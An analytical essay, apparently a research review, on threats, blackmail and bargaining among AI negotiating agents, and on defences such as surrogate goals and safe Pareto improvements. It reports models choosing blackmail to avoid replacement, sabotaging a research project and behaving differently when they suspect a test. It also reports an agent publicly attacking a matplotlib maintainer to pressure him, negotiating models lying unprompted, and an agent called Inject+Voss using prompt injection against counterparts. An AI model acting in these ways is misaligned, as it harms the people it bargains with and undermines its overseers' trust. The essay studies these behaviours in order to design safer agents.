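
Under the coding rule, a mention of breakdown counts as a threat only if the speaker uses it as leverage. The rules of the game impose the fallback and both agents know about it, so an agent that says talks may end that way is only giving a warning. But an agent can also cause a breakdown by refusing to lower its claim. If it says it will refuse unless its counterpart gives way, the message is a threat, because the agent controls the consequence. Without this rule, threats could appear to cause breakdowns only because agents mention the fallback more when talks are going badly.

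The distinction can be hard to draw. In one negotiation with the densities above, the self-driving cars' agent lowered its claim to 0.65 in the last round and urged its counterpart to accept, to avoid an allocation based on "outdated traffic models". In a private note, the counterpart called this a threat. It could have secured 0.35 by claiming that much, but it claimed 0.50 and ended up with 0.22. Because it refused, the self-driving cars got 0.78 instead of the 0.65 their agent had asked for.

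### Threats and pushes on the road

Of the 1,080 negotiations, 330 broke down. About 30% succeeded when both agents were told to bargain aggressively, compared with at least 99% when both were told to be fair.

Zhou and colleagues describe threats as sparse and don't draw conclusions about their effect. Their figures imply at least 160 threats among 4,958 messages, or about 3%. For nearly all of those 160, the agent wrote in its private note for that turn that it wanted to make the counterpart give way, but didn't write of any plan to punish it. Only 16 private notes in the whole experiment contained such a plan. Many of the threats may therefore have been bluffs, although an agent could have had a plan it didn't write down.

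In one breakdown that Zhou and colleagues chart, the combined claims rose from 1.05 to 1.42 over the five rounds, and the messages became more hostile, ending in a threat. The talks were already failing by then, so the example can't show that the threat caused the breakdown.

Pushes were more common. In talks that ended in agreement, the counterpart lowered its claim after 52% of pushes and raised it after 42%. In talks that broke down, it lowered its claim after 24% and raised it after 67%. Some difference is inevitable, because claims that start too high have to fall before the two sides can agree.

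Zhou and colleagues also report that in every breakdown, at least one agent raised its claim after a push or a dismissal, whereas this happened in only 20 of the 750 agreements. But most of the agreements ended in the first round, before either agent could raise a claim. A breakdown takes ten messages, so the 330 breakdowns account for 3,300 of the 4,958 messages. That leaves 1,658 for the agreements, which means at least 671 of them ended in the first round. Of the 79 or fewer that lasted longer, at least a quarter included this kind of escalation.

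### Blackmail and the problem of tests

In fictional workplace tests from 2025, a model learns that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the scenario left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose blackmail 96% of the time. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined whether the reasons models write down before acting explain this choice. They took reasoning that had led four other models to blackmail, removed individual sentences and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and blackmail was about as likely without them. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the engineer about the affair, had more effect. A model's stated reasons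 are therefore weak evidence of why it made a threat, though it could still have a motive it never writes down.

These tests measure how often a model attempts blackmail, not whether the engineer would give in. The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the 2025 work, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn that they deliberately searched for failures and often tailored the scenario details to particular models. A low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find a scenario in which it would attempt blackmail.

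Models may also realise that the stakes are fictional. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Willison, the model often said it was being tested when it faced the blackmail scenario and similar ones. Anthropic did not trust the results to reflect behaviour in a real emergency, so it chose not to publish them in full. But suspicion doesn't always make a model behave better. In a test of whether models would secretly sabotage a research project, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 where it did not.

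Lynch and colleagues also describe a case that happened outside any test. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure him into reversing the decision. The agent could still retract the attack, unlike the permanent reviews in the scheduling experiment, so the volunteer might have had a selfish reason to comply.

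## Tournaments and markets for negotiating agents

Payne's wargames and the blackmail tests put agents in situations where a threat was one of the obvious moves. In tournaments and markets, agents bargain over goods or contracts, and the people who write their instructions, or the models themselves, choose the tactics.

### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, since published in PNAS) reports on a competition at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so only the instructions differed. In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098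 negotiations across the two rounds.

In the chair negotiation, the seller could return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120. Any price in between would have left both better off, and Nash's formula gives $80. Yet 32% of these negotiations ended without a deal. The average agent gained about $28, but would have gained $40 if every pair had agreed.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and advocacy of one's own interests). The table gives their estimates of the difference in an agent's own gain between a rating of 0 and a rating of 100. Differences marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

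| Negotiation | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$12 | −$12 | −$2 (n.s.) | +$1 (n.s.) |
| Chair | +$6 | −$2 (n.s.) | +$6 | +$8 |
| Employment contract | +223 points | −66 points | +52 points (n.s.) | +56 points |
| Rental contract | +452 points | −179 points | −33 points (n.s.) | +20 points (n.s.) |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although their deals were usually slightly worse for them. In the rental negotiation, each agent got 500 points if talks failed, so

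average = deal rate × points per deal + (1 − deal rate) × 500

For agents with no dominance, the estimates imply that a completely cold agent reached a deal 49% of the time and earned 2,841 points per deal. A completely warm agent earned only 2,662 points per deal but reached a deal 74% of the time, so it averaged more overall, with 2,104 points against 1,652. To match that average with a 49% deal rate, the cold agent would have needed more than 3,700 points per deal, which is above the maximum of 3,500.

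These are all correlations, since nobody assigned warmth or dominance at random. The ratings may partly reflect how good the instructions were in other ways. One entry, rated 0 on both scales, only told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. In one sample negotiation, that agent was selling a chair and refused to go below $200. Entries like this make both traits look useful. Together, warmth and dominance explained no more than about 1% of the variation in money or points between individual negotiations.

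The evidence that dominance leads to breakdowns is weak. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse, but dominance was not significantly linked to the deal rate in any of the four negotiations. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations failed more often. But longer conversations would fail more often whatever the agents' style, because talks stop as soon as the two sides agree.

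In the first round, warmer agents earned more and dominance made no clear difference, though many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win. After seeing how their agents had done, those who entered the final still wrote instructions that were less warm and more dominant on average.

### Threats, tricks and free websites

GPT-4.5's definition of dominance included ambitious opening offers and the use of alternatives as leverage, so an agent could be rated highly dominant without making threats. Vaccaro and colleagues also measured eight features of the language in every negotiation, including gratitude, hedging and the number of questions, but none of them identifies threats or ultimatums. They have promised to release the transcripts, so other researchers could count the threats and ultimatums.

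At least one agent, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to lie about deadlines and to issue "ultimatums or threats", bluffing if necessary. It was rated 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. In a sample negotiation, it told a buyer that it would keep the chair unless it got $140. The buyer left, and the two sides together lost the $80 that a deal would have been worth. A more credible threat would not have helped the seller, because the buyer could get a similar chair for $120 and should have refused even if certain that the seller would keep this one.

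Other buyers were less careful. Therapist 2.0, an agent rated high on both scales, sold the chair for $126 to a buyer that had already mentioned the $120 chair at the shop. The seller asked about the buyer's living room, made small concessions and then offered a free cushion. The scoring counted only the price, so the buyer was $6 worse off than if it had walked away. Two transcripts are weak evidence of the average effect of either approach, but they show how a friendly agent can get a price that it could not have justified with an ultimatum.

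Some instructions called for much bigger promises than the cushion. One very warm prompt suggested offering to build the counterpart a website for free. The agent could not have built it, and the counterpart had no later round in which to complain. Agents in this tournament could therefore make promises without penalty, and a rational counterpart should have ignored any that did not affect the score.

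An agent called Inject+Voss deceived its counterparts by asking them to list their next offers and their best and final one, and assuring them that it would not be able to see the answers. This is a form of prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains instructions designed to make another agent act against its owner's interests. One buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss immediately accepted $120, which left the buyer with no gain. The agent came second in the competition for value claimed, but it was in the bottom 12% on its counterparts' ratings of the experience, which counted towards the overall ranking.

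NegoMate, the agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations, relied on preparation. Its instructions were to work out its goals, its limits and its counterpart's likely priorities before negotiating, and to keep this analysis hidden. Its counterparts gave it the second-highest ratings of any agent.

### Knowing what the counterpart wants

NegoMate's success suggests that understanding the counterpart helps, but other parts of its instructions may also have helped. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) isolated this factor in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the delivery date and the warranty. The researchers assigned each agent random private priorities, then gave a ranked summary of the counterpart's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither. They ran 100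 negotiations in each condition. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model from 2025, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

The study measures each side's utility on a scale from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract. The two sides' utilities added up to 1.096 on average when neither had information about the other, and to 1.148 when both did. But the side that received the information did not reliably benefit. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had information.

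The agents' written reasoning identified the counterpart's priorities correctly and early in the talks, but their offers made poor use of this information. If a seller can deliver a car early at little cost and learns that the buyer badly wants it within a week, the seller should offer early delivery in return for a higher price. To test for trades like this, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers for each new offer: how far it moved towards what the agent believed its counterpart wanted, and how far it moved towards the agent's own main priorities. In a good trade, both are positive. The agents often made the concession without a matching gain, like a seller who offers early delivery and asks for nothing back.

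The researchers also tried requiring each agent to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

To choose a threat or a promise, an agent has to work out what its counterpart values, and the programs of Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik and of Amgoud and Prade started with this step. The agents in the car sale could do this, but they were bad at asking for something worthwhile in return, which a threat or promise also requires. Cosentino and colleagues didn't test threats, so it is uncertain whether agents have the same weakness when making them.

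Revealing one's priorities also appears less risky than bargaining theory suggests. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents could gain by hiding how much they cared about a goal, whereas the buyer in the car sale gained when the seller knew its priorities. This may not hold against a stronger model, which might use the information to charge more for early delivery.

The opening price predicted the final agreement better than the agents' actual priorities did. In Kamenica's model of persuasion, an opening price would matter only if it carried information, for example about the lowest price the seller would accept. If the number itself pulls the agreement towards it, it works more like framing. In that case, an agent facing one of these models might gain more by naming a price first than by giving good evidence about the car.

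### Lies that nobody asked for

Entrants in the MIT competition chose their agents' tactics, but *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models business-school negotiation cases without assigning a strategy. Each model had a role, some private information and a limit of six rounds. In one test, two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer with several terms, and the researchers scored their joint gain. Pairs of MBA students averaged 0.874. GPT-5 scored significantly higher, at 0.960, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored significantly lower, at 0.800.

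A planning aid that made the models track both sides' interests and set goals for each round raised Opus 4.5's PieArena score to 0.903 and GPT-5's by a smaller amount, to 0.970. Cosentino and colleagues' template for trades had no such benefit, possibly because it covered a single exchange, while the planning aid covered a whole round and kept information about the counterpart up to date. The two results are also compatible because the PieArena score measures joint gain, not whether an agent used what it knew about its counterpart to get more for itself.

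Some models lied often without being told to. The researchers measured lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. xAI's models had much lower rates, mostly below or just above 10%. Frequent lying was not necessary for a high joint gain, because both Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 beat the students. Lying often could still have helped a model get a larger share. Smith and colleagues found large gains for agents allowed to lie, but only tested them when their counterparts couldn't check their claims.

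A model could enter the benchmark only if it showed that it would reliably walk away when no deal could benefit both sides. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that failed to walk away. Its buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent agreed to pay $900, apparently because the usual price was $1,000. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, finds that more capable models realise more of the available gains and more reliably avoid contracts that leave them worse off than no deal. It compares them with rational agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which should agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both sides. The chair negotiations at MIT took about ten messages on average, and almost a third failed.

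Such mistakes make it harder to tell which tactics work. A buyer that will pay $126 for a chair when it could get a similar one for $120 accepts the worse deal without being threatened. Expected-utility analysis assumes that an agent will refuse such a deal unless a threat makes its alternative worse.

### Trading for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted advertisements and haggled on Slack, the office messaging system, without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

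Anthropic ran four versions of this market, only one of which counted. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the mean price, which was about $20. The same buyer bought the same seller's broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

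People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the set of deals Haiku made for them.

The agents mostly used persuasion. The bicycle buyer had asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent pleaded poverty, although its advertisement had mentioned a budget of up to $100, and talked an Opus seller down from $75 to $65. Other agents invented details though nobody had asked them to deceive. One apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home.

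Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, which had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for the asking price, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. The adjustment may remove part of the effect, because a high asking price is a way of bargaining hard, and Cosentino and colleagues found that opening prices were closely tied to final agreements. But these sellers may simply have owned more valuable items.

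Anthropic concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. It assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, so the evidence about instructions is weaker. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded these for books the employees would like. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

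The agents in the book market also had trouble judging their own owners' tastes. An agent that gets these wrong can't tell how much its owner gives up in a concession. Each participant talked with Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agent put 61% of the 45 possible pairs of books in the same order as its owner, or about 27 pairs, while guessing would get about 22 or 23 right. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents didn't know about their owners rather than to how they traded.

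The finding about instructions may not generalize. All the agents in the MIT competition used the same model, yet their average gains in the chair negotiation ranged from about $10 to $49. In Smith and colleagues' scheduling experiment, instructions also greatly changed how often agents won their preferred slot. A request to "negotiate hard" in a short interview is a much smaller change than a detailed strategy or permission to lie. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompts affect how well their agents perform.

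The size of the gap between models is uncertain too. Stanford HAI reports that in retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than when both agents were equally capable. Yale has since analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), but its announcement on 5 December did not name the models or the winner.

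### Few ways to do harm

We can learn little about threats from these tournaments and markets because the agents had few ways to hurt each other. An agent could hold out or walk away, but walking away only deprives the counterpart of what it would have gained from the deal, which is $40 for a buyer about to pay $80 for the chair. In Project Deal, participants listed more than 500 items, so a disappointed buyer could often spend the money on something else. No agent could file a damaging review, as in the scheduling experiment, or use force, as in the fishing dispute. If agents in these markets rarely made threats, it may only be because they lacked the means.

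The agents also had little incentive to bargain aggressively. The MIT agents met for single negotiations, so they couldn't build a reputation for carrying out threats. The agents in Project Deal traded on behalf of colleagues, and one participant asked his agent to be nice for that reason. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and expects agents that trade for corporations to face very different incentives.

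Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Walking away from such a deal can do far more damage than walking away from the sale of a chair. Suppose a supplier earns $1 million a year from one retailer and could replace only half of that elsewhere. If the retailer's agent ends the relationship, the supplier loses $500,000 a year. If the agent demands a cut of $50,000 a year, the supplier's critical risk is 10%, the same as Bob's when he faced Alice's button.

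## Making agents safer to threaten

A designer who expects other agents to threaten a program can try to discourage them by making the program refuse every threat, or by rewriting its goals so that giving in is never worthwhile. The designer can also add a surrogate goal, which draws threats towards something harmless. This leaves threats as likely as before but limits the damage when an agent carries one out.

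### Refusing every threat

Alice can only lose by threatening Bob if he is sure to refuse, but his policy deters her only if she knows about it and believes it. Suppose she always presses the button after a refusal. Each threat then costs Bob $1,000 if he pays and $10,000 if he refuses. If a policy of refusal deters a share d of threats, it is cheaper than paying only when

(1 − d) × $10,000 < $1,000

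so it has to deter more than 90% of them. If a reputation for paying would double the number of threats, the policy has to deter only 80%.

Bob can make his refusal more believable by ensuring that he would lose something if he backed down. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which publicly says it never pays ransoms to terrorists and would lose credibility if it did. The essay also reports an argument that being bad at prediction can be an advantage. If an AI can predict people perfectly but they can't predict it, people can prove to the AI that they will refuse, but the AI can't prove to them that it will carry out a threat.

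If Alice has committed herself too, neither can back down and Bob loses everything. He might try to avoid this by refusing only if she hasn't already committed. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, explains in its 2026 research agenda that such exceptions are risky because an agent that yields to commitments gives others a reason to make them. An agent may therefore decide to stay inflexible.

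Refusal also makes threateners worse off, and they may retaliate. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, argues that they could punish agents for adopting such a policy in order to discourage others, though he doesn't consider this a decisive objection. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, make a similar point about commitments in general. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of some money and the other can only accept or refuse. Subgame perfection predicts that the second player will accept almost nothing, but in experiments people often settle on an equal split. An agent that commits first therefore can't assume that others will take the best option it leaves them.

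### Changing what the agent wants

Miller and colleagues suggest that an advanced AI could publicly rewrite its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes for it, so that giving in to blackmail carries a large penalty. If Bob were such an AI, a penalty worth more than $9,000 to him would make him refuse Alice's demand even if he were certain that she would press the button. An AI would usually make such a change only if the change left it better off by its old goals, it cared how other agents treated it, and those agents could at least partly observe its goals.

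A fixed penalty fails against a big enough threat. If someone demands $1,000 and threatens a loss worth $1 quadrillion, the critical risk is one in a trillion, so an agent that maximises expected utility might pay a stranger who is almost certainly lying. Miller and colleagues think an AI might rewrite its goals to become immune to such threats. Baumann mentions Stuart Armstrong's proposal to cut off the utility function at a certain level. If Bob counted no loss as worse than $100,000, his critical risk for a $1,000 demand could never fall below 1%. But once he faced a loss of $100,000, he would do nothing to stop it from growing.

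Being able to rewrite its goals also helps an agent make threats. Suppose Alice were an AI, and Bob could see that she had made breaking her word painful to herself. He could then be certain that she would press the button if he refused to pay and would not press it if he paid, so she could demand almost all of his $10,000.

Miller and colleagues also imagine two agents who must agree on how to divide $100 or both get nothing. An agent that would suffer enormously from getting less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both agents are like this, they will get nothing, as happens when agents make other rival commitments.

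It is also hard to specify which demands the AI should refuse, which is again the problem of choosing a baseline. Miller and colleagues say the demand for $80 seems close to blackmail, but ask how it differs from a reasonable demand for $50, or from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The AI might also want to stay willing to bribe some enemies to become allies.

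Other agents may also doubt that the change is permanent. The AI could hide a virus that later restores its old goals, and it would have a reason to do so if it changed its goals only to influence others. Miller and colleagues expect AIs to spend resources guarding against such reversions, which makes the change less attractive.

In one of their examples, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet enemies, so it rewrites its goals to make green paperclips seem terrible. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which gives it more paperclips, as it originally wanted. A surrogate goal works similarly, but it only has to make the enemy's action harmless to the AI's original goal.

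### A harmless target

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a threat against a business, in which Alice tells Bob she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves a local market.

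Suppose that leaving would cost Bob $300 and be worth $200 to Alice, and that the advertisements would cost him $1,000. Bob's AI agent, which decides how to respond, gives in to such threats 60% of the time. Alice always carries them out if the agent refuses.

Before Alice makes any threat, Bob instructs his agent to care as much about her burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements, and he lets her verify this. Alice can now threaten to burn $100 instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and works just as often, but if the agent refuses, she burns her money and Bob's business is unharmed.

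| Alice's threat and the agent's policy | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, agent gives in 60% of the time | $80 | $580 |
| Burning money, agent gives in 60% of the time | $80 | $180 |
| Advertisements, agent always refuses | −$100 | $1,000 |

The surrogate goal saves Bob $400 on average and leaves Alice no worse off, so she has no reason to punish him for adopting it. Bob also doesn't need to estimate how likely she was to threaten him or what she expected to gain, as he would if he offered her money to leave him alone.

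Bob still loses the market 60% of the time, because the surrogate goal only removes the harm from threats that fail. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before adding other defences. If the agent later adopts a policy of refusing threats, any punishment for that policy would fall on the surrogate goal.

The arrangement works only if Bob's agent will sometimes give up a $300 market to stop Alice from burning her own money. Once Alice has made that threat, Bob would rather his agent ignored it. But if she expected him to override the agent, she would go back to threatening him with advertisements. Bob therefore has to commit to the surrogate goal, just as he would have to commit to refusing threats.

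Baumann's example of a surrogate target is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Such spheres hardly ever exist, so an agent that hates them can pursue its other goals normally. The threatener also shouldn't be able to attack the surrogate and the original goal with one action. For example, preventing murder would be a poor surrogate for an agent that wants to survive, because a death threat would target both. Baumann prefers a surrogate with no upper limit, such as one that makes larger spheres worse, so that a threatener can raise the stakes without adding a second threat against the original goal.

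### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that is guaranteed to leave nobody worse off, however the agents would otherwise have bargained. Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want to annex the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative who can send an army to claim it, and if both do, there is a war. The countries could instead instruct their representatives to send only an unarmed leader, and to treat a clash between the leaders' claims as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before, but if they would have gone to war, the two leaders now make conflicting claims and nobody fights. Each country's instructions must be visible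 and must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed rival.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the representatives. They must never choose an option when a different one would be better whatever the other side does. They must also play the same way in any two games that have the same structure, even if the labels and the scale of the payoffs differ.

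Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a numerical example. Two players each choose to dare or to swerve, and both suffer if neither swerves:

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
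| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Under the agreement, the players only write down "dare" or "swerve", and a binding contract determines what they then do. If both write "dare", they clash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each −2 on average. If only the first writes "dare", the second concedes completely, which gives payoffs of 8 and 0, and the first then gives 3 back to the second.

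The players don't have to agree on who would have swerved or on what division is fair. Each could expect to win and still sign the agreement. Nash's formula requires them to agree on what would happen without a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that in randomly generated games, safe Pareto improvements are substantially more common and larger if the players can pay each other. If the players can also trade with an outside party, a safe Pareto improvement exists in almost every game in which their interests are not directly opposed.

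It is less clear that each player would want to sign. A player may demand more if conflict has become less harmful, much as an insured driver may take more risks. Suppose Bob notices that refusing a surrogate threat does him no harm, and chooses an agent that gives in only 20% of the time. Alice's average gain falls from $80 to −$40, so she has as much reason to oppose his surrogate goal as she has to oppose a policy of refusal.

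The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so won't make their counterparts bargain harder, and it has two candidate tests for this. The first compares an agent's demands with those it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part, and the second with those it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% with that knowledge, passes only the first test. The group doesn't yet know which test is necessary.

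Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which gives them another thing to bargain over. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies how far such improvements can help agents that do form probabilities about each other's behaviour. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper gives conditions under which each agent prefers to take part and ends up no worse off than if it had fully given in to the others' demands. But each agent has to be able to verify how the others' commitments would have responded to different commitments. Oesterheld has also pointed out a more basic gap in the argument. Showing that an agreement is better than the default doesn't show that it is better than every other strategy, such as refusing all threats.

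### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead.

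They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on examples in which it responds to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** The model checks for a surrogate threat, translates any it finds into an ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation. Each step is a separate conversation, so when the model decides whether to give in, it doesn't know that the original threat was harmless.
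- **Three steps with fine-tuned translation.** This is the same procedure, with a model trained specially for the translation step.

The main measure was the squared difference, averaged over the scenarios, between a model's probability of giving in to the surrogate threat under each method and its original probability of giving in to the ordinary threat. For example, if a model originally gave in to the advertisement threat 60% of the time and now gives in to the burning threat 50% of the time, the squared difference is 0.01. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times, so chance alone could produce a gap. Two identical agents that give in half the time would have an average squared difference of 0.025, and the researchers corrected for this kind of noise.

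| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when burning money was not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much the worst | Just over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might waste its owner's resources in such cases, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The three-step method does well because the model handles a case as it normally would if it detects no surrogate threat.

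Simple prompting also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, while fine-tuning and the three-step method left those responses almost unchanged. Prompting greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't affect GPT-4's scores. The other methods had little or no effect on either model's scores. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step method is the best overall.

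The models date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, so they didn't test whether fine-tuning would also do best on a stronger model. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, and the researchers got valid three-step answers from it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may handle these steps better, but the Center on Long-Term Risk says that in its experience, current models still reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements. It plans to test whether they endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements.

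The test also required adjusting the models' usual behaviour. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made matching trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The models were therefore instructed to give in to highly effective threats and ignore pointless ones. The results show that a model can apply the same policy to both kinds of threat, but they don't show whether that policy is good.

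Translation was easy because a model could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, Bob might respond to the attack advertisements by running positive ones, and that response has no obvious equivalent when the threat is to burn money.

### Will the threatener switch?

There was no threatener in the experiment, so it couldn't show whether one would choose the harmless target. If Bob's agent treats both threats identically, Alice has no reason to prefer burning money, and any doubt about the surrogate goal will make her choose the advertisements. Let s be the probability, in her estimate, that the goal is real, and suppose that otherwise the agent ignores the surrogate threat. Her average gain from threatening to burn $100 is then

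s × 0.6 × $200 − (1 − 0.6 × s) × $100 = $180 × s − $100

which equals the $80 from the advertisements only if s is 100%.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out. If the agent took burning $50 as seriously as $100 of advertisements, Alice would prefer threatening to burn money as long as she was at least 87% sure that the surrogate goal was real. But this also makes threats more attractive. Alice would threaten Bob with the advertisements only if she expected his agent to give in more than a third of the time. If she is sure the goal is real, the $50 threat is worth making when she expects the agent to give in more than a fifth of the time.

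Oesterheld and colleagues also mention making the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats. If it gave in to the advertisements 55% of the time instead of 60%, they would be worth only $65 to Alice, and she would prefer to burn money. But a threatener that ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, would then carry out its threats more often, so the researchers tried to leave the agent's responses to ordinary threats unchanged.

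Bob may not know how large an incentive to offer. If Alice has already paid for unused advertising space, the advertisements might really cost her only $70, which makes them worth $92 to her on average. She would then keep threatening to use them. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener with private knowledge of such expenses and of any damage to its reputation. A larger discount deflects more threateners but weakens the target's bargaining position.

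It can also be hard to prove that the goal is real. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that observers usually infer an agent's goals from what it does, but a well-designed surrogate goal doesn't affect behaviour until someone makes a threat. The agent could spend money protecting the goal to show that it cares, but that would be wasteful. Baumann hopes that developers can build AI systems whose goals others can inspect directly. If Alice remains unconvinced, she threatens Bob with the advertisements and his agent responds as it would have without the surrogate goal. An unconvincing surrogate goal therefore leaves him no worse off, whereas an unconvincing policy of refusal could cost him $1,000.

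Errors in detection could leave him worse off. If the agent fails to recognize a surrogate threat and ignores it, Alice burns her money and has a reason to use advertisements next time. If it mistakes something else for a surrogate threat, it may concede for nothing. While developing their prompts, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it and gave in to pointless threats, so the researchers changed the instructions to specify real banknotes belonging to the threatener.

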